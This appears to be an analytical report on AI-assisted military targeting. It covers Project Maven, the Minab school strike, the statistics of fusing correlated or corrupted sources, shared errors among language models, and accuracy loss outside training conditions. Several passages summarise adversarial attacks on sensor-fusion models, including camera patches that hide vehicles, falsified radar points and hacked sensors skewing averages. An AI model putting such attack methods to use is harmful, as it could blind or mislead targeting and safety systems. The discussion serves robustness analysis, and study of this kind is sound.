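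Army leaders hoped that Maven would let a unit choose or dismiss a thousand targets an hour. If 20 people split that work equally, with one person per target, each would have 72 seconds per decision. But the corps's soldiers sometimes turned algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall, so a small team can still be sceptical of the system.

### What a command does with the time it saves

Drew Cukor, who led Project Maven, bases his case for fusion on analysts' time. In a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS, he said that before these technologies people spent "like 3 percent of our time" analysing data and the other 97 percent gathering it. This sounds like a recollection rather than a measurement, and it comes from the person whose project was supposed to solve the problem. Jack Shanahan, one of the generals who oversaw Maven, had earlier said that analysts spent 80 percent of their time on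 mundane tasks, according to an article on the website of Palestina Komitee, a Dutch campaign group.

The complaint is credible. CSIS describes analysts who had to consult several disconnected systems, including printouts from terminals in different places. Even 80 percent would be a huge waste, but the exact percentage matters less than how a command uses the time it saves.

Suppose a command spends 97 minutes gathering data on each target and 3 minutes thinking about it, and new software cuts the gathering to 2 minutes. The command could still handle one target every 100 minutes and think about each for 98 minutes. If it instead keeps to 3 minutes of thought, it can process 20 targets in the time one used to take. At the same error rate, it would then make 20 times as many mistakes in that time.

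In Iran, the United States used much of the gain from Maven to hit more targets. Its forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven.

### Records, checks and commanders

Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, is also the best-known supporter of the view that people and records matter more than architecture. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, calls him Project Maven's founding director, though CSIS gives that title to Cukor. Former military officials told Albergotti that the fault for the strike lay with the people who study satellite photographs and build target lists years before a war. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because even an internet search could have revealed the school.

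Shanahan gave his own account in CFR's *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a panel discussion held about three months after the war began, though he said he knew few facts about the case and was relying on 36 years of experience. He said the site was a deliberate target, meaning one selected in advance, and was already in the database. The school had moved into part of an existing military compound, so new images may have looked much like old ones, and people missed the change. He also thought Central Command probably had too few targeting experts. He said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. The Decoder relays a harsher judgement, that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

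The history of the database supports him. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the mid-2010s some American targeting data on places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and that intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, updating several thousand targets there took more than a year. A fused platform can distribute a corrected record in seconds, but somebody must first re-examine the site and correct the record. At Minab, analysts reviewed the building several more times after the 2019 note, but nobody updated the database. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on precision warfare, also says in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* that nobody checked what was on the ground before the strike.

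The most damaging evidence is that commanders reportedly disregarded warnings they already had. According to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's targeting systems had flagged some Iranian records as outdated, and that senior commanders approved some strikes based on those records anyway. Two sources gave "expediency" as the reason. If that is right, better connections alone would not have been enough. But a warning that a record is old is much easier to dismiss than a note that the building is now a school, so the analyst's note might have stopped a commander whom the general warning did not.

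American doctrine makes commanders responsible for the decision to strike, but it makes target vetting, a check on the underlying intelligence, optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting before the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, said she always returns to "human responsibility and accountability", according to Air Force Times.

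The institution that decides how many people check targets is also responsible. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Crootof (2026) compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and 10 civilians in 2021. Crootof notes that the Pentagon later hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, then eliminated their positions under Hegseth. Researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents had found that misidentification caused half of the civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. They also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This counts against the idea that careful checking makes a force less effective, though it doesn't prove that the extra care caused the success.

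These points explain wrong strikes much better than they address the concern about an outage, because good records and careful commanders are little help to a staff whose only platform has stopped working.

### Whether the platform changes how people check

Critics accept that people should have checked, but argue that a system's design affects how much checking people do. Defense One (2026) concludes from the school strike that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that before the attack on Iran, staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. Some staff at Central Command also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

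Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Even if that is true, the critics may have a point. An analyst who collects a record from five tools is likely to see its dates and gaps, while one who sees a finished entry on a map may assume that somebody has already checked it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who want more of these systems, also warn that staff may check less because they believe the system "already cross-checks everything". When an intelligence agency keeps the database, a company runs the software and a command picks the targets, each can also believe that checking is someone else's job.

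Some of the pressure on the staff had causes other than Maven. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first day of strikes, and the Pentagon under Hegseth cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. But a government can demand a thousand strikes in a day only if its staffs can prepare them, and Maven made preparing them much easier.

At the CFR panel, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimated that a thousand strikes in a day would leave about 70 seconds for each decision. A thousand strikes in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds, but that is the gap between strikes, not the time anyone spent reviewing a target. Several people can review targets at once, and staff can start days before the war begins. There is still no agreed answer to Feldstein's underlying question of how much time a proper review needs.

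Shanahan has moved some way towards the critics on this. He used to say that automation would give analysts more time to review their work, but he told the panel he is no longer sure, because the pressure to do more has become so intense. He wants the military to test people, machines and the two together on real data and compare their performance. For example, two staffs, one using the old tools and the other a fused platform, could receive the same list of targets with some outdated records planted in it. Both would work first to a tight deadline and then to a generous one. If the staff with the platform missed more of the planted records even with plenty of time, the critics would be right to blame the architecture. If it did worse only when rushed, commanders could fix much of the problem by slowing down.

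## Whether more data sources cancel errors or share them

Adding sources to a platform such as Maven should in principle make its output more accurate. If a radar places a missile launcher too far north and a drone places it too far south, combining the two reports cancels part of the error. But this works only if the sources have different errors. The combined report repeats any error they share, often with higher confidence than any single source had.

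### Averaging ten sensors

For example, ten sensors might each estimate how far along a road a vehicle is. Each is right on average, but its readings have a typical error (standard deviation) of 100 metres. If the errors are independent, the high and low readings partly cancel, and the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of sensors. For ten sensors, it is 100/√10, or about 32 metres.

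The sensors may share a cause of error, however. They might all work out their own positions from the same satellite signal, which an enemy is jamming. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two sensors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For *n* equally good sensors with standard deviation *s*, the variance of the average is

s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The sensors' separate variances contribute s²/n, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The overlap between pairs contributes s²r(n − 1)/n, which approaches rs² and stays there. The typical error is the square root of the total:

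| Number of sensors | Error if r = 0 | Error if r = 0.1 | Error if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 m | 100 m | 100 m |
| 2 | 71 m | 74 m | 81 m |
| 5 | 45 m | 53 m | 66 m |
| 10 | 32 m | 44 m | 61 m |
| 100 | 10 m | 33 m | 55 m |
| Unlimited | 0 m | 32 m | 55 m |

If the errors of n sensors have a correlation of r with one another, the sensors are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, ten sensors are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, and adding more sensors can't raise that number above 1/r, or about 3.3.

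Software that treats the ten sensors as independent will still report an error of 32 metres when the true figure is 61. If the errors follow a bell curve, its "95 percent" range will contain the vehicle only about 70 percent of the time. An officer who relies on that range to judge whether a bomb would hit the neighbouring house will greatly underestimate the risk.

The formula also assumes that the sensors are right on average. If all ten use a map that is 300 metres off, their average is 300 metres off too, and their close agreement does not reveal the error.

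Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the effect of this kind of shared bias. They gave 15 fairly small language models 529 numerical estimation questions and averaged the answers of teams of up to 30 copies of one model. If the answers to each question had been independent and unbiased, a team of 30 would have cut the error by 74 to 79 percent. The median cut was 1.7 percent, because copies of the same model repeated the same error on a given question. When the copies debated their answers, the spread between them fell by 93 percent but the shared error hardly changed, so an observer might have mistaken their growing agreement for greater accuracy.

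### One record counted three times

The same problem arises with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a building is military. Say that a staff starts with a 10 percent probability that it is, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three reports then arrive, and each is nine times likelier if the site is military than if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by nine for every independent report:

(1/9) × 9 × 9 × 9 = 81.

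Odds of 81 to 1 are a probability of about 99 percent. But if all three reports copy one record, only the first is evidence. The odds are then (1/9) × 9 = 1, or a probability of 50 percent. The staff sees three matching reports either way, but it has a strong case that the site is military only if the reports are independent. If they copy one record, it should send a drone to look.

Software can count the reports correctly only if each one is labelled with the observation it came from. Deleting identical files would not be enough, because a copy may have new wording, a later date and another agency's letterhead.

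Systems can also count the same data repeatedly when they exchange estimates. *State Estimation* (2026) describes connected robots that send each other their estimates and treat every message as new information. Two observation posts could make the same mistake. If each has seen a vehicle once, with an error of 100 metres, combining the two sightings can reduce the error to 71 metres at best. Suppose the posts take turns sending their latest estimate, and each merges what it receives as if it were independent. After six messages and no new sightings, one post's software will calculate an error of 22 metres.

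The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends sending only new information where possible. Otherwise it suggests a cautious method called covariance intersection, which never overstates the accuracy of the combined estimate, however much the two original estimates overlap. If each estimate has an error of 100 metres, the method reports a combined error of 100 metres, while ordinary fusion would report 71. This wastes some information if the estimates are independent. The textbook also advises engineers to keep comparing the errors the software reports with the actual errors, since a lasting gap suggests an overlooked correlation or some other fault.

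### When one source lies

An average gives every source some influence, including one that an enemy controls. Suppose four reliable sensors place a vehicle at 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 kilometres along the road, and a hacked one places it at 95. The mean is 23 kilometres. If the hacker changes the false reading to 995, the mean moves to 203, and a large enough false reading can move it any distance.

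The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, stays at 5.0 both times. Even if two of the five sensors are hacked, it must fall within the range of the other three readings, but a hacker who has hacked three controls the median.

This protection makes the estimate less precise when no sensors are corrupt. If there are many sensors and their errors follow a bell curve, the variance of the median is π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the mean. A force that uses the median therefore needs about 157 sensors to match the precision of the mean of 100. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the readings at each end and averages the rest, usually loses less precision, but it is safe only if the corrupt share is no larger than the share dropped at each end.

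Computer scientists have studied this problem in networks where some machines may send arbitrary false results. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) proves that a method can tolerate corruption in just under half the machines if it groups their results into batches, averages each batch, and takes a kind of median of the averages. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that even a good method can't remove all the error that corrupt machines cause. If a fraction α of *m* machines are corrupt and each machine holds *n* pieces of data, the trimmed mean's error is on the order of α/√n + 1/√(nm). Adding machines shrinks only the second term, so the error from the corrupt fraction remains.

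The median and the trimmed mean don't correct an error that every source shares. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that if all the readings move by the same amount, the mean, the median and the trimmed mean also move by that amount. The median and the trimmed mean can also discard a correct report as an outlier, for example when four databases list a building as a barracks and one analyst has noticed that it is now a school.

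### When a camera goes dark

Combining sources can even give a worse answer than using the best one alone. If a radar and a camera have independent errors of 100 metres each, their average has an error of 71 metres. If the camera's error rises to 300 metres at night and the software still weights the two equally, the average has an error of 158 metres, worse than the radar alone. Software that adjusted for the camera's decline would give the radar nine times the camera's weight, and the error would be 95 metres, slightly better than the radar alone. The harm therefore comes from using an out-of-date estimate of the camera's reliability.

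Experiments on self-driving cars show the same effect. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested BEVFusion, a model that combines cameras with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. On a standard detection score, the model reached 0.714 with both sensors working, while a version that used only LiDAR reached 0.693. When the experimenters darkened the camera images, the combined model fell to 0.679, below the LiDAR-only version.

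The cameras were also a poor backup for the LiDAR. When the experimenters deleted all the LiDAR data except a 90-degree arc in front of the car, BEVFusion's average precision, another measure of detection, fell by 89 percent, and that of a second model, TransFusion, fell by 95 percent. Deleting every camera image lowered each model's score by only about a tenth. Although both models used two kinds of sensor, they depended almost entirely on LiDAR.

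Other models depend on the camera instead. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine cameras with radar, attacking one sensor at a time. They blurred or distorted the images in eight ways. They also falsified the radar's distances, added ghost objects to its data or deleted real points. Strong motion blur cut the precision of the two object-detection models by about a quarter and multiplied the worst-hit model's error in judging distance by five. The image attacks altered only the forward camera's view, so blinding every camera might do more damage.

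Deleting 70 percent of the radar points, by contrast, lowered detection precision by less than 3 percent. Zhou and colleagues explain that these models find objects mainly with the camera and filter out radar points that don't match. This makes a false radar signal fairly harmless, but it also means the radar can't help much when the camera fails.

An attacker may not need to target the sensor that a model relies on most. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes a printed patch that hid a vehicle from models combining cameras and LiDAR. The patch affected only the camera data, which such models usually rely on less than LiDAR data. Many engineers had assumed that a second sensor would expose an attack on the first.

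*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six camera-LiDAR detectors against 16 kinds of corruption. Losing some camera images or some laser echoes did little harm, but losing some of both at once did a lot. Under corruption, the detector that scored best in clean conditions kept an average of 62 percent of its clean score, while a more robust one kept 67 percent. In simulated fog, performance held steady when visibility dropped from 300 metres to 150 but collapsed at 50, so a test in light fog alone would have missed the failure.

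Better design can limit the damage. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports on a model whose developers randomly switched off a sensor during training. With no LiDAR, the model kept 67 percent of its average precision, compared with the 5 to 11 percent that TransFusion and BEVFusion kept in a somewhat easier test. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes a model that estimates how far to trust each sensor at each moment. It lost 1.2 points when a sensor failed, against about 5 for a comparable model. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) describes a simpler method that passes on only the intact sensor's data when the other's is missing or corrupt.

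Enemy decoys are harder to handle than a broken camera, because the sensors work properly but the scene they record has been faked. A good inflatable tank may fool a camera and a radar at the same time.

### Programs and models that make the same mistakes

Different sensors use different physics, but the software that interprets their data has no such natural source of variety. Engineers have long hoped to create it by having separate teams develop the software. If three teams each write a program for the same task without talking to each other, and the computer takes the majority answer, the other two programs should outvote one team's mistake.

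In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with a missile-defence problem in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests.

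Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle errors of geometry. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

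Knight and Leveson concluded that voting would be less reliable than the theory predicted, but not that it was useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers later published a reply. Butler and Finelli added in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can show that separate versions fail independently, because the failures are too rare to count.

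Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Using several companies' models and three programming languages, they obtained 48 programs that passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, against 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake, drawing a circle through three points where the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

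Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of the gain came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst group of three failed 419. Even 419 failures would have been very unlikely if the programs had failed independently.

Language models share errors in a similar way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models on about 12,000. In the first set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the second set, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Part of the gap may exist because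 some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but shared errors can mislead a vote whatever their cause.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same among newer models that judged which of two answers was better. Ten judges, built from five small models with two styles of prompt each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

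Buying from several companies is therefore weak protection against shared errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives some reasons: companies train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. A second supplier would have helped the Pentagon when it fell out with Anthropic, but its model might well have misread the same intelligence report in the same way.

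### When a vote helps and when it hurts

Two groups of models with the same average correlation between pairs can also differ a great deal in how often every model is wrong. When that happens, no voting rule can pick the right answer, because no model gave it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent, more than twice the 2.3 percent that the correlations between pairs predicted. The 5.2 percent figure is rough because it rests on so few problems.

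A majority vote can be wrong even when some of the models voting are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right. The weaker models outvoted the better ones, and models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

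*Odds Law* (2026) helps explain these mixed results. If every voter is more likely right than wrong in all circumstances, the majority of a large enough group will almost always be right, even when shared conditions make all the voters more or less accurate together. If some circumstances give every voter a less than 50 percent chance of being right, the majority will probably be wrong in those circumstances, and adding voters makes an error more likely.

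For example, suppose 101 models vote on whether a vehicle is a tank. Each is right 80 percent of the time on clear days and 40 percent in fog, and apart from the effect of weather, their errors are unrelated. If one day in twenty is foggy, a single model is right 78 percent of the time overall, and the majority vote about 95 percent. But in fog the vote is right only about 2 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a single model. Fusion has made the system more accurate on average but also more brittle. This may be the most important result for military use, because an average taken over ordinary days would show only the improvement.

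### When everyone uses the same ranking

The sources discussed so far all feed one decision, but a shared model can also feed many separate decisions. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop everywhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argue that a monoculture can do harm even without the kind of shock people usually worry about, such as a disease that kills the whole crop.

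In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a more accurate algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, and the second firm hires the next person on it. If they use separate evaluators, the second firm's evaluator judges the remaining candidates independently and may notice someone the first underrated.

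Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than human evaluators but leaves two firms with worse hires on average if both use it than if neither does. Each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, so both use it. This result depends on the algorithm being only moderately better than the evaluators. If it were nearly perfect, both firms would gain by sharing it.

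Two teams searching for hidden missile launchers could lose the benefit of an independent second look in the same way, if both work from the same list. But the firms have this problem because they compete and nobody can tell them to stop, whereas a commander can order the second team to make its own list. Central authority could therefore protect variety that separate users would each give up.

The size of the danger is also in dispute. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much total welfare a similar hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. A military may care more, however, about the one case that everybody misses. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared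 with 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of those rejected were probably unsuitable for every firm. But if 20 headquarters screened warnings this way, a real threat that one model ranked low would often rank low with the rest too.

### What a fused system needs to know

Fusion reduces error when the sources fail for different reasons and the software weights each one by its current reliability. For example, radar works in darkness when a camera may not, and an intercepted radio message is a good check on both. Fusion produces false confidence when the software counts shared evidence as separate, or gives a failing source the same weight as before. The number of sources a platform has is a poor guide to which outcome to expect.

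Developers can measure shared errors by running the sources on cases with known answers, such as sites that someone has recently visited, and counting how often they are wrong together. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set of such cases before anyone relies on a vote. A peacetime measurement may not hold in wartime, because jamming, smoke or a deception campaign can affect many sensors at once. If the correlation between the ten sensors on the road rises from 0.1 to 0.6, their true error grows from 44 metres to 80, but software still using the old correlation reports 44.

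Separate tools that copy the official database share its errors too, but a shared platform can label every report with its original source and count each observation once. If it drops the labels when it merges reports, it may count the same observation several times and show the commander 99 percent confidence when the evidence supports only 50 percent.

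## How far the models fail outside their training conditions

Software that weights its sources by their current reliability needs a way to detect when one of them has become unreliable. Military tests have shown since at least 2021 that a model's own confidence score can fail to signal this when it is needed, after distribution shift has made the data in use differ from the training data.

### What the early tests measured

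In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. The program did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from a second sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program's accuracy fell to about 25 percent, but its stated confidence was 90 percent. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

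The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so outsiders can't tell which change lowered the program's accuracy. The published account also omits the earlier accuracy, the number of images and the number of possible answers. The number of possible answers matters because 25 percent accuracy would be no better than guessing among four equally common types of object, but much better than guessing among fifty, though still poor.

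For a fused system, the false confidence is worse than the low accuracy. Confidence of 90 percent implies odds of 9 to 1 that a label is right, but accuracy of 25 percent implies odds of 1 to 3. Software that treated the stated confidence as accurate would overstate the odds by a factor of 27. It would also give this source more weight than one that reported lower confidence but was right far more often.

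Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, attributes this sort of brittleness to training data with too many images from one viewpoint. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians. Armed forces have plenty of overhead imagery but can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side. Some developers fill the gap with synthetic images generated from real ones, but a synthetic overhead image of a launcher helps only if it resembles a real one.

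The best-known figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson. Analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, according to a summary in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Sputnik (2024), a Russian state outlet with an interest in belittling Maven, quotes a passage in which the objects are tanks and Maven's figure could drop to 30 percent on a snowy day. Manson's later interviews describe the same pattern.

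Neither account states whether the soldiers and the software saw the same images, how long the soldiers had, or whether snow lowered the soldiers' score too. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's developers struggled to judge their algorithms partly because they had no baseline for human performance. The developers also thought it was unfair to compare the software with people, since it could search areas too large for any human team to cover and leave a person to check what it found.

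Project Maven's models succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan but only 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book on the project. The book also reports that in Ukraine in 2022 the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage.

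| Test | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions | Main gap in the public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force recogniser, disclosed 2021 | "Performed well" | About 25% | Which of three changes mattered |
| Maven and tanks, reported 2024 | About 60% (soldiers 84%) | 30% in snow | Soldiers' score in snow |
| Maven models moved to the Philippines | 70% in Afghanistan | 30% or lower | What counted as a success |
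| Maven models in Ukraine, 2022 | Not given | 10 to 30% before retraining | Score after retraining |

None of these figures measures how often the software flags things that aren't there, which a commander would need to know. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. Suppose an area of 100 square kilometres contains 50 tanks, and the software finds 60 percent of them. Staff would then receive 30 correct detections among about 1,000 false ones. At ten seconds each, they would need nearly three hours to dismiss the false ones.

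A detector with a poor average can still be useful. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, yet during one live raid an algorithm spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of a planned strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second.

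### What more data has fixed

The models used in Ukraine recovered after American staff gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks queuing on the road to Kyiv, and asked Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers for better algorithms. Manson recalls in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* that some of the retraining took place overnight (Bateman and Manson, 2026). By May 2022, about three months into the war, the XVIII Airborne Corps was regularly passing possible targets to Ukraine, and it passed 267 on its busiest day.

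The long Russian column was a lucky source of training data because it showed many real tanks in the right landscape and weather, and a future enemy may not provide similar data. The time a model needs to adjust is also a problem for a force that plans to win quickly. In the 2026 war with Iran, a model that needed even a week to adjust would not have been ready for the opening strikes, when its users relied on it most.

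In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to gather images of Chinese ships in advance of a possible war with China, and in 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data. On a drone boat with only one camera, a drop of ocean spray can interrupt tracking. A second lens would help with that far more than additional pictures of destroyers.

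Recognition on board drones has been harder still, and Manson reports that it has not yet succeeded. Fitting one model to many kinds of drone is difficult, and some manufacturers prefer their own algorithms. Planners have told her they would accept more mistakes at sea than on land, because in wartime merchant ships would have had time to leave the area. This is reasonable if nearly every ship left in the area is hostile, since even a mediocre detector would then mistake few civilian ships for hostile ones, but the argument fails if some merchant ships stay.

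CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy figures for different terrain or weather. Civilian tests suggest that more capable models still fail outside their training conditions. In driving software tests that Liu and colleagues published in 2025, detectors that coped with moderate fog still failed in dense fog.

A collection of papers on autonomy from the Modern War Institute (2026) says that today's algorithms "cannot dependably generalize" and that changing a background colour may be enough to make one perform worse. This fits the narrow detectors that Maven used in the Philippines, each of which might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. It is too sweeping for large language models, because they train on far more varied material and users can give them new facts in a document without retraining them.

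This advantage helps with some kinds of shift more than others. A staff can tell a language model that a new missile has a range of 300 kilometres, but can't so easily tell a vision model what that missile looks like under a net in the snow. And when a language model in Maven looks for patterns among thousands of detections, those detections still come from the vision models. It may spot an absurd one, such as a tank in the middle of a lake, but a bus mislabelled as a tank on a military road would look normal.

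### Plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has published more about how AI performs at planning than at recognition. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments give software companies about two weeks to build planning tools, then compare the tools against military staff.

| Round | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | Battle management decisions | Seven times faster with AI | No more mistakes than people |
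| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | AI: ten plans in about 8 seconds. People: three in about 16 minutes | On a par with people overall |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Plan operations across air, sea, space and cyber | AI: under a minute. People: about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% usable. People 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, match and plan in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one officer's account | Not published |
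| Latest DASH round | Joint planning under a Space Force officer | No figures | No figures |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the AI worked about 400 times faster than the staff in the second round. But Major General Robert Claude, who helps lead the project, admitted that not all of its plans were completely viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of software proposing an infrared-guided weapon when clouds would have blocked its view.

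Claude did not say how many of the ten plans would have worked. The official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025), reports that the software was about as accurate as people. It adds that in one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Both officers' accounts can be true, because the human plans may have had just as many faults.

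Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of the 300 would be faulty. A planner could not read 300 plans during an air battle, and would look only at the few the software ranked highest. The Air Force has not published the share of those top-ranked plans that were valid, which matters much more than the average across all plans.

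The cloud mistake resembles a shift in the relationship between the inputs and the correct answer. The same weapon and target make a good match on a clear day and a bad one under cloud. If the software's inputs don't include the weather, they are identical on both days. More data on weapons and targets would not fix this, but adding the weather might.

The results improved a great deal in the third round. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of people's plans. The problems included protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, which few Air Force planners had trained for.

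Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues had no test in which people and machines faced the same surprise. DASH-3 comes close to one, and the machines outperformed the people. Both sides started with about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. People forgot or misremembered the details under pressure. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, told Breaking Defense that the computer does not forget them.

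The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which Ohlund himself raised in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The organisers had chosen problems that would push the staff outside their normal training, and at least one participant had no experience of electronic warfare. The 97 percent figure is for the best of several tools. Its developers had also put all the briefing data into a consistent format and translated the written passages into a form the software could use. Part of its success therefore came from people putting unfamiliar data into a familiar form before the test began, and in a war somebody would have to keep doing that as new reports arrived.

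DASH-3 also did not properly repeat the conditions that had caused trouble in DASH-2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay. The 97 percent score is therefore weak evidence that the tools would now notice a cloud over the target. The surprises were also limited in kind, because the briefing documents described the weapons that mattered, and an enemy weapon that appears in no document would be a harder test.

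Later rounds of the experiments have been more realistic, but public reports of them include less about the quality of the plans. The May 2026 event linked tools from different companies, so that one identified an object, another matched a weapon to it and a third wrote the plan. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions. Neither that article nor ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, which describes a round led by a Space Force officer, gives the share of plans that were usable. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund promises more ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those will be more informative about war but harder to score.

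### Noticing an unfamiliar input

The simplest protection against shift is a list of the conditions under which developers have tested a model. Software can check the sensor type, camera angle, region and season against this list before it accepts a detection. A rule that rejected data from untested sensors would have stopped the Air Force recogniser from labelling anything in the second half of its test. CSET similarly recommends that commanders decide in advance when, where and for what purposes their staff may use a system.

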